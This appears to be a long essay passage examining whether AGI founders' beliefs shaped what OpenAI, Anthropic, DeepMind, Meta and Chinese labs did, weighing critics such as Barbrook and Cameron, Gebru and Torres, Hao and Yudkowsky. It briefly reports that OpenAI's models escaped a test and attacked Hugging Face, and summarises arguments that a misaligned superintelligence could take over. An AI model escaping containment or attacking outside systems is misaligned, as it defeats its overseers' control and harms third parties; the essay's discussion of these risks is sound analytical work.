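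The stronger reply is that people already face the danger. If a reckless rival is going to impose a 10 percent risk on everyone, a newcomer who lowers it to 7.5 percent benefits them, and they would probably consent if asked. This argument holds only if the newcomer's estimates are right. The people at risk can't check those estimates, and every lab can make the same excuse by citing its rivals.

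The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will do the work. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what others do if we refuse. The founders' position is harder to defend than George's in that they created new programs, while he would only slow down an existing one. But they also believe AGI could do enormous good, which makes their position easier to defend in that respect.

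Amodei now writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and he wants governments to help set the pace. This is more than most companies offer, but it gives the public a say in how fast the technology is developed after the companies have decided to build it.

Amodei's case for building AGI depends only partly on rivals. Someone who builds it only because others would build it anyway should welcome an enforceable agreement that stopped everyone, but Amodei calls stopping undesirable as well as infeasible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he thinks it is possible and wants the benefits. So even if every rival could be made to quit, he would still have a reason to continue, and he would need to justify the risk by what AGI could do for people.

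## What do critics say about this culture, and how are they answered?

A founder who says that AGI's benefits justify its risks is asking other people to trust a forecast. Critics have attacked the forecast, the founders who make it and the culture they came from, often for opposite reasons. Some think the founders exaggerate what AI will do because exaggeration attracts money. Others expect AI to be as powerful as the founders say and think the founders are far too calm about it.

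### The Californian Ideology

Much of the political criticism goes back to *The Californian Ideology* (1995), an essay published fifteen years before DeepMind was founded. Barbrook and Cameron, two media theorists at the University of Westminster, argued that the technology industry had combined "the free-wheeling spirit of the hippies and the entrepreneurial zeal of the yuppies". Both groups distrusted the government, the hippies because it paid for weapons and the yuppies because it interfered with business. People who believed that technology alone would bring freedom could agree with both groups without choosing between them.

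Barbrook and Cameron thought this belief required people to forget who had paid for the technology. The US government provided almost all of the internet's funding for its first twenty years. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. When Japanese companies threatened to take over the chip market, California's libertarian chip makers willingly joined a government-sponsored cartel.

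Some critics pointed to Minitel as an alternative, an online network that France's state telephone company launched in 1981. The company gave free terminals to anyone who would do without a paper directory, and millions of people were soon booking tickets and discussing politics online.

"The Californian Ideology," by Barbrook and Cameron, cites the £17,470 that the British government spent on the Difference Engine, which it calls the first computer. This example works against their argument, because Charles Babbage never finished the machine. Louis Rossetto, the publisher of *Wired*, a magazine the essay criticized, replied that the essay showed "profound ignorance of economics" and that Europe's state technology projects had nearly all been disasters. France's state-run Minitel network was a success, though the internet overtook it and France closed it in 2012. The internet itself began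 as an American government project and grew quickly once businesses joined in, which supports the mixture of public and private effort that Barbrook and Cameron recommended.

Their point about public money also applies to AI. Canadian research grants supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks for years before Google and its rivals bid for him.

The point about free markets applies less well, because most technology founders in the 2017 survey favored higher taxes and universal health care, and several AGI founders have asked for regulation. Schneider (2025) argues in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* that the old beliefs returned in force in 2025. Technology executives stood behind Trump at his inauguration, and companies competed for military contracts and dismissed the teams that policed their platforms. Marc Andreessen told the *New York Times* that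 the Californian ideology was "real and correct". Schneider blames "innovation amnesia", the habit of forgetting existing social arrangements when a new product undermines them, as when cities accept ride-hailing apps instead of building decent public transport.

"The Californian Ideology" (1995) fits Andreessen well but hardly fits Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory safety tests. It also can't explain why founders would build something they feared, because the Californians it describes were optimists.

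Barbrook and Cameron called the Extropians a cult. Their theory about AI was that white Californians feared the poor people who worked for them and dreamed of mechanical servants who would never rebel. Gary Kamiya, a critic at *Salon* who accepted the main points of their essay, found this theory ludicrous. The essay supports it with science fiction and gives no evidence about what AI researchers wanted.

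### TESCREAL and eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a more detailed argument about prejudice in 2024. Gebru had helped to lead Google's research on AI ethics and lost her job in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR. Torres is a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series of articles on modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

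TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is the hope that people will merge with machines and settle the universe. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, wrote a manifesto for it in 2010. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes his prediction that AGI would let people upload their minds and gain an "indefinite lifespan".

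In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres try to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Most AI researchers used to build systems for particular tasks. Gebru and Torres argue that people from the seven movements in the TESCREAL acronym made AGI the goal instead and supplied much of the early money. They say these movements want to improve the human species, as eugenicists did. They trace the values behind AGI to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century" and find many of the same prejudices in the movements today.

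Jaiswal's (2025) summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes two waves of eugenics. In the first, governments tried to control who had children, and American states sterilized more than 60,000 people. In the second, which began late in the twentieth century, supporters hoped that parents would choose to improve their children with genetic technology. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in the second wave. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In 1996 Nick Bostrom made a racist claim about intelligence on the Extropians' email list, and he apologized for it in 2023.

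Some of the first replies came from the left. In a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh called an earlier version of the argument guilt by association. They argued that socialists and progressives supported eugenics too, so a historical link to it could discredit almost any modern political movement. They also pointed to a long tradition of left-wing writers who hoped technology would transform humanity. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan doubts that the label is very informative, because it joins groups that disagree with each other.

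These disagreements are about the main question, whether to build AGI at all. Yudkowsky wants to stop it, while accelerationists want to build it as fast as possible. Gebru and Torres could reply that members of the same movement often disagree, and that both sides still assume AGI will matter more than anything else.

The critics are mostly right about where the goal came from, since DeepMind's founders found their first big investor through the Singularity Summit. The link to eugenics is a much weaker explanation of what the companies did. Huxley's presidency of a eugenics society doesn't show that prejudice about race or disability affected any decision at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

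Belsunces Gonçalves also applies a label too broadly when he describes Yudkowsky and Hinton as "cyberlibertarians", people who see democratic governments as obstacles to technology. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down advanced AI by treaty, and Hinton has called himself a socialist.

### Testing a machine meant to do everything

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on their claims about eugenics. Engineers test a product against a list of what it should do and the conditions it must withstand. AGI is supposed to do practically anything, so nobody can write such a list for it.

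Suppose a company gives a program n randomly chosen tasks and it fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when

p ≈ 3/n,

so after 3,000 tasks without a failure, the company can be fairly confident that the program fails less than 0.1 percent of the time. That works for a program that reads X-rays, because the company can collect a fair sample of X-rays from hospitals. It doesn't work for a system that will do whatever anyone asks, because nobody can take a random sample of requests that people haven't thought of yet. Even if they could, a failure rate of 0.1 percent would mean a million failures in every billion requests.

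Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with a clear and limited purpose. Defenders of AGI can answer that people are general too, yet hospitals let surgeons operate after testing a sample of what they know and supervising them for some years. AI companies also test for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, which is easier than proving that a model is safe in every situation.

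But a surgeon operates on one patient at a time, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaws. Testing can also be dangerous, as OpenAI learned in July 2026 when its models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Gebru and Torres seem to be right that a company can't establish in advance that an AGI is safe, but they still have to show that limited systems could provide the benefits people want from a general one.

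Some researchers also object to making AGI a goal of science. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that this goal has mired the field in controversy, because researchers disagree about what AGI is, what its risks are and whether claims about it have any scientific standing.

### Hao's empires

The journalist Karen Hao focuses more on who is harmed by the founders' beliefs. In *Empire of AI* (2025), she compares AI companies to colonial empires. In her account, the companies take resources that belong to other people, such as books and art, and pay very little for some of their labor. They employ or fund so many AI researchers that they largely control what the public learns about the technology. They also claim to be good empires that must grow to defeat bad ones. Belief in AGI serves as their civilizing mission, since almost any present harm looks small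 next to a cure for every disease.

Hao's evidence about labor comes largely from Kenya. A contractor for OpenAI paid workers there roughly $1.30 to $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which were used to train software to filter out such material. Some of the workers described lasting psychological harm. Hao also reports on people in Chile and Uruguay who opposed data centers because water was scarce there.

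Her account of water contained a serious mistake. She wrote that a data center Google planned in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. In November 2025 Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruist group in Washington, pointed out that this was wildly wrong. Google's plans allowed for 169 liters a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the most it could use was

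169 × 86,400 ÷ 88,000 ≈ 166 liters a day

for each resident, or about as much as the residents used themselves. Masley thought it would really have used about a fifth of that. The official figures Hao relied on had confused liters with cubic meters, and she issued a correction. Masley also objected that a global forecast in the book counted a great deal of water that power plants return to its source.

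Masley belongs to one of the movements Hao criticizes, but his arithmetic is right. The correction removes her most dramatic example of what AI takes from poor communities. It doesn't affect her reporting from Kenya or her complaint on behalf of writers and artists.

The comparison with empires has other limits. Hao accepts that AI companies haven't used the violence of the old empires. The Kenyan workers could also refuse the job, although poverty made that difficult. Clothing and mining companies pay low wages in poor countries without believing in AGI, so the belief may be more an excuse for this treatment than its cause. The belief better explains the size of the data centers, because a company that expects AGI soon has a reason to train the largest model it can afford.

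Hao would prefer smaller systems that people have agreed to, such as a speech recognition program that a Māori broadcaster built with recordings from its own community. She also praises AlphaFold, but it came from DeepMind, whose founders raised money to build AGI.

### How AGI came to seem inevitable

Founders often talk about AGI as if it were beyond anyone's control. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) studied how they do this in two essays from 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published on September 23, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October and about ten times as long.

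Barkett finds the same habits in both:

- **They disclaim prophecy and then prophesy.** Amodei said he disliked AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He went on to predict cures for most diseases, a doubled human lifespan and an "eternal 1991", meaning a permanent victory for liberal democracy.
- **They present AGI as the next stage of history.** Altman moved from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age", and summed up decades of expensive choices as "deep learning worked".
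- **They admit a problem and quickly move on.** Altman acknowledged that AI would change jobs, then observed that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- **They describe a future that needs their companies but leave out the business.** Neither man discussed revenue, investors or competitors, and Amodei mentioned Anthropic only twice.

Barkett argues that two rivals with such different styles wouldn't write so similarly unless their companies' position pushed them to. This argument is weaker because Amodei spent more than four years at OpenAI and the two men had worked through many of the same ideas together. Two essays are also a small sample. Barkett admits that there is no comparable company to test the theory on, and that close reading can't show whether anyone believed the essays.

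A simpler explanation is that executives describe AGI as inevitable to please investors and as beneficial to calm regulators. Barkett accepts this as partly true but thinks such essays also help give the executives the authority they already seem to have. When the head of an AI company writes on behalf of humanity and newspapers discuss the essay, readers get used to the idea that speaking for humanity is his job. That seems plausible, though only a study of readers could confirm it.

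Barkett proposes making the companies appear in public as businesses with interests of their own. Anthropic's stock market listing in 2026 did some of this, because the law required the company to disclose its costs, its risks and who controls the votes. But a prospectus is for investors, and the people in poor countries who are promised help in both essays have no similar document and no say in the plan.

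Fisher and Severini cover a longer history, from Vinge and Kurzweil to Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* and Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023). They argue that people who expect AGI to transform society disagree with skeptics more about history than about computers. Believers must assume that a machine can be intelligent and that people could recognize its intelligence. They must also assume that patterns from the distant past will continue and that new inventions will keep overcoming obstacles faster than obstacles appear.

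The last assumption is far from obvious. One study that Fisher and Severini cite estimated that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. If so, research effort must double every 13 years to keep progress steady. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on surveys of experts instead of Kurzweil's curves, but about 68 percent of the people surveyed came from conferences that the survey's creators had organized. The forecasts may therefore have reflected the beliefs they were supposed to test.

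Skeptics have also relied on curves to make forecasts. In 2005 Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent opponent, fitted a curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72 percent, but in the United States it has passed 90 percent. Fisher and Severini also blame universities, where historians and philosophers mostly refused to discuss such questions and left them to the industry.

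The critics' most important claim is that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. OpenAI's origins fit this claim well.

### Was it only hype?

Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025 that AGI "remains almost entirely speculative". He based this on statements by AGI's promoters, which he sorted into nine kinds of uncertainty, including what AGI is, when it will arrive, what it will be used for and how it will make money. According to reports he cites, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to define AGI as a system that could earn at least $100 billion in profits.

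Since then, AI has solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, and it writes most of the code at the leading labs. Anthropic's revenue makes it harder to say that nobody knows how to make money from this research. None of this proves that AI will end poverty or death, but people who predicted in 2015 that machines would soon do difficult intellectual work were much closer to the truth than most of those who laughed at them.

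Many of the forecasts also had dates, so people can check them, despite his complaint that nobody can. Legg said in 2011 that there was an even chance of AGI by 2028, and gave the same date twelve years later. In 2024 Amodei said powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and Altman expected superintelligence in perhaps "a few thousand days". Three thousand days after his essay is December 2032. Some of these predictions may fail, though the loose definition of AGI will make it easy to argue about whether they have.

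Critics object that a few people chose the direction of AI. Founders and investors decided, without a public vote, to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on general-purpose models instead of on alternatives such as thousands of specialized tools for medicine and science. The objection still stands despite AI's progress, and is in some ways more serious because of it, since the decision would have mattered much less if the models had failed.

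### AGI as a religion

Some scholars think the founders' beliefs are best understood as religious. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argued that writers such as Kurzweil had taken over the structure of Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. In those visions, the present world is full of suffering and death, a great transformation is close, and afterward people will live forever in better bodies.

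The founders and their circle have said and done much that fits this reading. Fisher and Severini note that when Kurzweil was asked in a documentary whether God exists, he answered "Not yet". In 2013 Altman wrote on his blog that the most successful founders "are on a mission to create something closer to a religion", and that forming a company turns out to be the easiest way to do it. Hao reported that Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy at a retreat for OpenAI's leaders to represent an AI that had turned against human values. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko described a kind of hell, suggesting that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known about it and not helped to build it.

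This helps explain some behavior that money doesn't, such as researchers turning down enormous salaries and companies splitting over doctrine. It also suggests a danger, because people who expect salvation may accept a good deal of harm on the way to it.

The comparison to religion doesn't show whether the founders are right. An astronomer who found an asteroid heading for Earth would also warn that the end was near and ask for money. A more useful test is whether believers can change their minds, as Yudkowsky did in 2002. Amodei says it is dangerous and "quasi-religious" for AI leaders to see themselves as saviors, although Barkett's reading of his essay suggests that this habit is hard to avoid.

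### Critics who fear AI more than the founders do

Belsunces Gonçalves suspects that talk of extinction mostly helps the companies. He calls it a source of "wishful worries", which draw attention away from biased software, lost jobs and energy use while making executives look like humanity's guardians. His criticism may be true of some executives, but it poorly describes Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ask governments in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to shut down the companies' main business.

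Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than designing its goals as they would design an engine, and that nobody knows what goals it will pursue in new situations. Evolution shaped humans to have children, for example, but humans invented contraception. In their view, a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would have no reason to leave people the resources they need to live, and people could not stop it.

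They therefore see the founders' optimism as the main danger. They compare AI developers to alchemists, who had great confidence but no working theory, and give Musk's idea that a truth-seeking AI would be safe as one example. They want a treaty that would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, was among the reviewers who were not persuaded. He thought the comparison with evolution was weak, because developers can examine a model and retrain it when it behaves badly. He also expected AI to improve gradually enough for people to learn from weaker systems before building stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system too weak to take over may behave differently from one that can, so good behavior in the first is weak evidence that the second will behave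 well.

This is close to what Gebru and Torres say about testing, though they would include Yudkowsky's views in the bundle of ideologies they blame. Both pairs of critics conclude that companies are building something whose safety they can't check. They disagree about whether it will be powerful enough to kill everyone, but a person can leave that question open and still think the companies should have to prove more before they continue.

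### The case for ambitious founders

The general defense of founder culture is that ambitious people with unreasonable confidence produce most large advances, and that everyone else gets nearly all the benefit. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations. On that figure, for every dollar that innovators earn, other people gain

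97.8 ÷ 2.2 ≈ $44.

Established companies are also often slow to turn their research into products. Google's researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, but OpenAI turned it into a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people. If cautious managers had run every AI company, students and programmers might have waited years longer for a useful AI assistant.

Nordhaus's estimate is an average over decades of ordinary products, most of which couldn't do much damage. It doesn't subtract harm to outsiders, and it counts the value of inventions without showing that founders were responsible for that value. Barkett cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who traced the internet, GPS and touchscreens largely to public investment. Founders did valuable work in turning these existing technologies into products people wanted.

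The defense also conflicts with the founders' own reason for going ahead. Altman justified OpenAI by saying someone would build AGI anyway. If that is true, he and the other founders deserve little credit for the cures and wealth it may bring, because those would have come without them. If they made AGI arrive much sooner, they deserve more credit but are also responsible for the earlier danger.

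## Did the founders' beliefs change what the companies did?

If Altman was right in 2015 that someone would build AGI anyway, then what he and the other founders believed didn't matter much. Computers were getting cheaper, neural networks were starting to work, and the largest technology companies had billions of dollars to spend. Capital and competition might have produced much the same AI companies even if nobody had read Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

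If beliefs mattered, believers should have funded AGI research before anyone could see a profit in it. Their companies should also have sometimes given up money or speed for a principle, and companies with other origins should behave differently.

### Who paid before there was a profit?

DeepMind is the best evidence that belief came first, because its earliest investors funded the company before large companies began competing for neural network researchers. Of those investors, Tallinn is a better example than Thiel, because Thiel's taste for unpopular ideas could explain his investment regardless of what he thought about superintelligence.

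But Google was interested in neural networks for its own reasons. It started Google Brain in 2011, and the next year the team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats in pictures from YouTube. Google was also adding neural networks to the speech recognition on its phones. Competition grew after it bought Hinton's company in 2013. Facebook opened an AI laboratory that December under Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, and in 2014 the Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain.

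These companies mostly wanted better search, advertising, translation and photo sorting, but they had far more money than the believers. OpenAI spent about $11 million in 2016, its first full year. Google's parent company spent $13.9 billion on research and development of every kind. If only 1 percent of that went to AI, it was still

0.01 × $13.9 billion = $139 million,

or more than twelve times OpenAI's budget. OpenAI's donors therefore didn't rescue a neglected field, as DeepMind's early investors arguably had.

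The founders' beliefs may have changed the direction of the companies' work. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and used it for translation. OpenAI used it to train larger and larger general-purpose models, reaching GPT-3 by 2020. A company that expected AGI had a good reason to spend a large part of its budget on one enormous model before anyone knew whether customers would want it.

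Still, other companies weren't far behind. Baidu researchers reported in December 2017 that errors fall predictably as models and their training data grow, two years before OpenAI published its better-known version of this result. Google announced a capable chatbot called Meena in January 2020 but didn't release it to the public. Without OpenAI, someone would probably still have built a product like ChatGPT within a few years. The timing is fairly strong evidence that belief got DeepMind started, but much weaker evidence that there would be no AGI companies without such beliefs.

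### Promises OpenAI didn't have to keep

OpenAI has never publicly invoked its charter's promise to help a careful rival that gets close to AGI first. The nearest it came was probably the proposal for cooperation that Hassabis turned down around 2019.

This doesn't prove the promise was insincere, because OpenAI's leaders may never have thought a rival was ahead. But if Amodei's 2024 forecast is right, Anthropic may already be close enough to AGI to meet the charter's two-year condition, and the two companies have kept competing. A promise with conditions this flexible is poor evidence of belief until keeping it requires a sacrifice.

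The events of November 2023 were a harder test of whether the founders' beliefs changed what OpenAI did. On Friday the 17th, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They had the legal right to dismiss him. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

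By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, 738 signed a letter threatening to go unless the directors resigned. That was

738 ÷ 770 ≈ 96 percent

of the staff, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, according to his later testimony, but nothing came of it. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat.

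The dispute was mainly about whether the directors could trust Altman, not about safety versus money. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board reported in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other things. By her account, the dismissal was relevant to safety even if no particular product had alarmed the directors.

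The employees' motives are just as hard to separate. They had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and those shares would have been worth little if the company fell apart. Many also admired Altman, and the directors had told them almost nothing about what he had done wrong. The directors might have kept more support if they had given a better explanation.

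Whatever the motives, the crisis is strong evidence that the directors had less power in practice than they had on paper. They could legally have refused to give in, and Toner reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But almost everyone who knew how to build the models was ready to do the same work at Microsoft, on Microsoft's computers. The directors could have destroyed OpenAI without slowing the technology much, so they gave up control.

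### What the charity gave up in 2025

OpenAI's need for capital also changed its legal structure. In December 2024 it proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, it kept the plan to convert but decided to leave the nonprofit in control. The founders had put the nonprofit in charge because of their beliefs, but it kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors largely because public officials could have blocked the deal.

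OpenAI completed the new structure in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. OpenAI also removed the caps on investors' returns.

Whether this was a good trade for the charity depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have limited investors and employees to a total of $1 trillion, a figure invented for this example. The example leaves out shares that OpenAI issues later and the extra shares the foundation can receive if the company's value rises more than tenfold.

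| Value of OpenAI | Charity's part under the caps | Charity's part at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.25 trillion | $0.25 trillion | $0.325 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The charity does better under the new terms until the company is worth about 1.35 times the total of the caps, and much worse after that. If OpenAI's leaders still believed in 2025 that nearly all of an AGI's value would lie above the caps, they gave up most of what they had promised to humanity. They could reply that investors wouldn't otherwise have supplied the money to build AGI. SoftBank, for example, had the right to cut its investment sharply if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. That reply may well be correct, but it would mean that the need for capital determined the terms, which is the rival explanation.

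### When Anthropic paid for its beliefs

Anthropic offers better examples of a company giving something up for its beliefs. It finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because its leaders feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude didn't reach the public until the following March. According to *The Atlantic*, OpenAI had hurried partly because its employees heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. The delay didn't prevent the race, and it may have lost Anthropic the most valuable head start in the industry. But Anthropic was a small company and might have struggled to serve many users. Almost nobody expected a chatbot to become so popular, so Anthropic's leaders probably didn't know how much they were giving up.

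Military work is a clearer case, because Anthropic's rivals faced the same choice. Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million because it refused to drop its restrictions for the Pentagon. The Pentagon then blacklisted it, and Axios reported that competitors accepted the "all lawful use" terms it had rejected. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted them too.

But the principle behind the refusal was narrower than it may sound. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that journalists later asked Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the American campaign against Iran. He conceded that he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but said the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a person had made the final decision.

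### The pledge to pause

In Anthropic's safety policy, belief gave way to competition. PC Gamer quotes a statement in the original 2023 version that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. Some employees had told outsiders that this was a firm commitment.

Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, saying it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update yet. The new version dropped the pledge to pause. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor, and a board member defended the change as an alternative to binding the company in advance. Anthropic also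 blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the pledge with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for outside review. It also has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". By July the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A company that can rewrite its limits whenever it likes hasn't really limited itself, though frequent revision can be sensible when a technology changes this fast. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some of them now consider every lab's safety commitments worthless.

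The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. This is some of the best evidence for the rival explanation, because the four companies have very different origins. Zuckerberg didn't found Meta to protect the world from AI, yet Meta treated its pledge much as Anthropic did. The pattern also fits the 2013 racing model.

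Anthropic and OpenAI said within a few days of each other that they wanted the option to slow or pause development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. But they wanted other well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify, and no company promised to stop first.

### Six weeks

In November 2026 Anthropic did go first, in a small way, by postponing the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if necessary. A commenter on StanislavKrym's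 post about the announcement pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to making them safer.

The effect on the world looks very small. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although they thought their model was slightly too low. Taking the middle of that range,

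2.5 days ÷ 42 days ≈ 6 percent,

so about 94 percent of the delay would disappear. The main reason is that Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects this promise to matter more. If Anthropic kept it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence at 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates aren't independent, because both come from the AI Futures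 Project's model.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver needs to stop. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading the details.

However, what Anthropic stood to lose is better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than the benefit to the world. Six weeks is a long time in such a close race, and Anthropic could lose customers to a competitor's better model even if the date of AGI hardly moved.

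Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier, and they had since dipped below the $83 offer price. On the morning of the announcement they were up about 8 percent to $98.85, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh. With about 17 billion shares in the company, that was a gain of roughly

17 billion × ($98.85 − $98.85 ÷ 1.08) ≈ $124 billion.

The rest of Amodei's essay, or unrelated news, may have caused some of the increase. But it's hard to call the delay a financial sacrifice for shareholders. Albergotti (2026) thinks the industry's calls for pacing have more to do with business models than with the AI itself, because a race to spend billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. Slower development would also let a company earn more from each expensive model before replacing it.

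The founders' voting control meant that ordinary shareholders couldn't have stopped the delay even if they had opposed it. The listing therefore hasn't yet shown what Anthropic would do if caution reduced its share price and its employees' savings. The six-week delay is moderate evidence that belief can still slow the company down when the cost is bearable, but only weak evidence that belief would prevail if the cost were much higher.

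### Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot

Meta is the closest example of what competition produces without a founding belief in AGI. LeCun led or influenced its AI laboratory for the lab's first ten years, and he thought fears of extinction were badly overblown. In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's goal was now general intelligence and that it would have about 350,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips by the end of the year. In 2025 he created a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each.

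So Meta, a social media company, ended up with the same goal, the same chips and many of the same people as the AGI companies. But Zuckerberg's announcement came fourteen months after ChatGPT's release. Belief may have helped start the race to build AGI, and competition then drew in people who didn't share it. Meta is strong evidence that a company can continue the race without the founders' ideology, but we can't tell from it what would have happened if OpenAI had never existed.

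DeepSeek is a different kind of comparison because its founder does believe in AGI. Liang Wenfeng made his money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade shares. He bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export, and started DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money. In interviews, Liang described AGI as the goal and curiosity as a large part of the motive. He said he wasn't looking for quick profits, and DeepSeek then gave its best models away.

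Like the early DeepMind and OpenAI founders, Liang paid for research before it had an obvious return, but he hasn't made fear of AI part of his company's purpose. DeepSeek has no published safety framework. This suggests that belief in AGI makes people willing to spend money on it, while fear of AGI makes them write safety policies. But DeepSeek may also lack a framework because companies in China tend to leave such policies to the government.

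Moonshot AI looks more like an ordinary startup. Yang Zhilin, a researcher who had worked at Google and Facebook, founded it in Beijing in 2023, also to build AGI. The e-commerce company Alibaba became a major investor. Moonshot at first kept its leading models closed. It released one openly in July 2025, six months after an open model made DeepSeek famous, and did the same with Kimi K3 a year later. Yang may have come to believe in openness, but a company trying to catch up also has a commercial reason to give away models, because they attract developers who would otherwise use a competitor's.

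### Grades for safety

The most systematic comparison is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, not including Moonshot, on areas ranging from testing to whistleblower protection.

| Company | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
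| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

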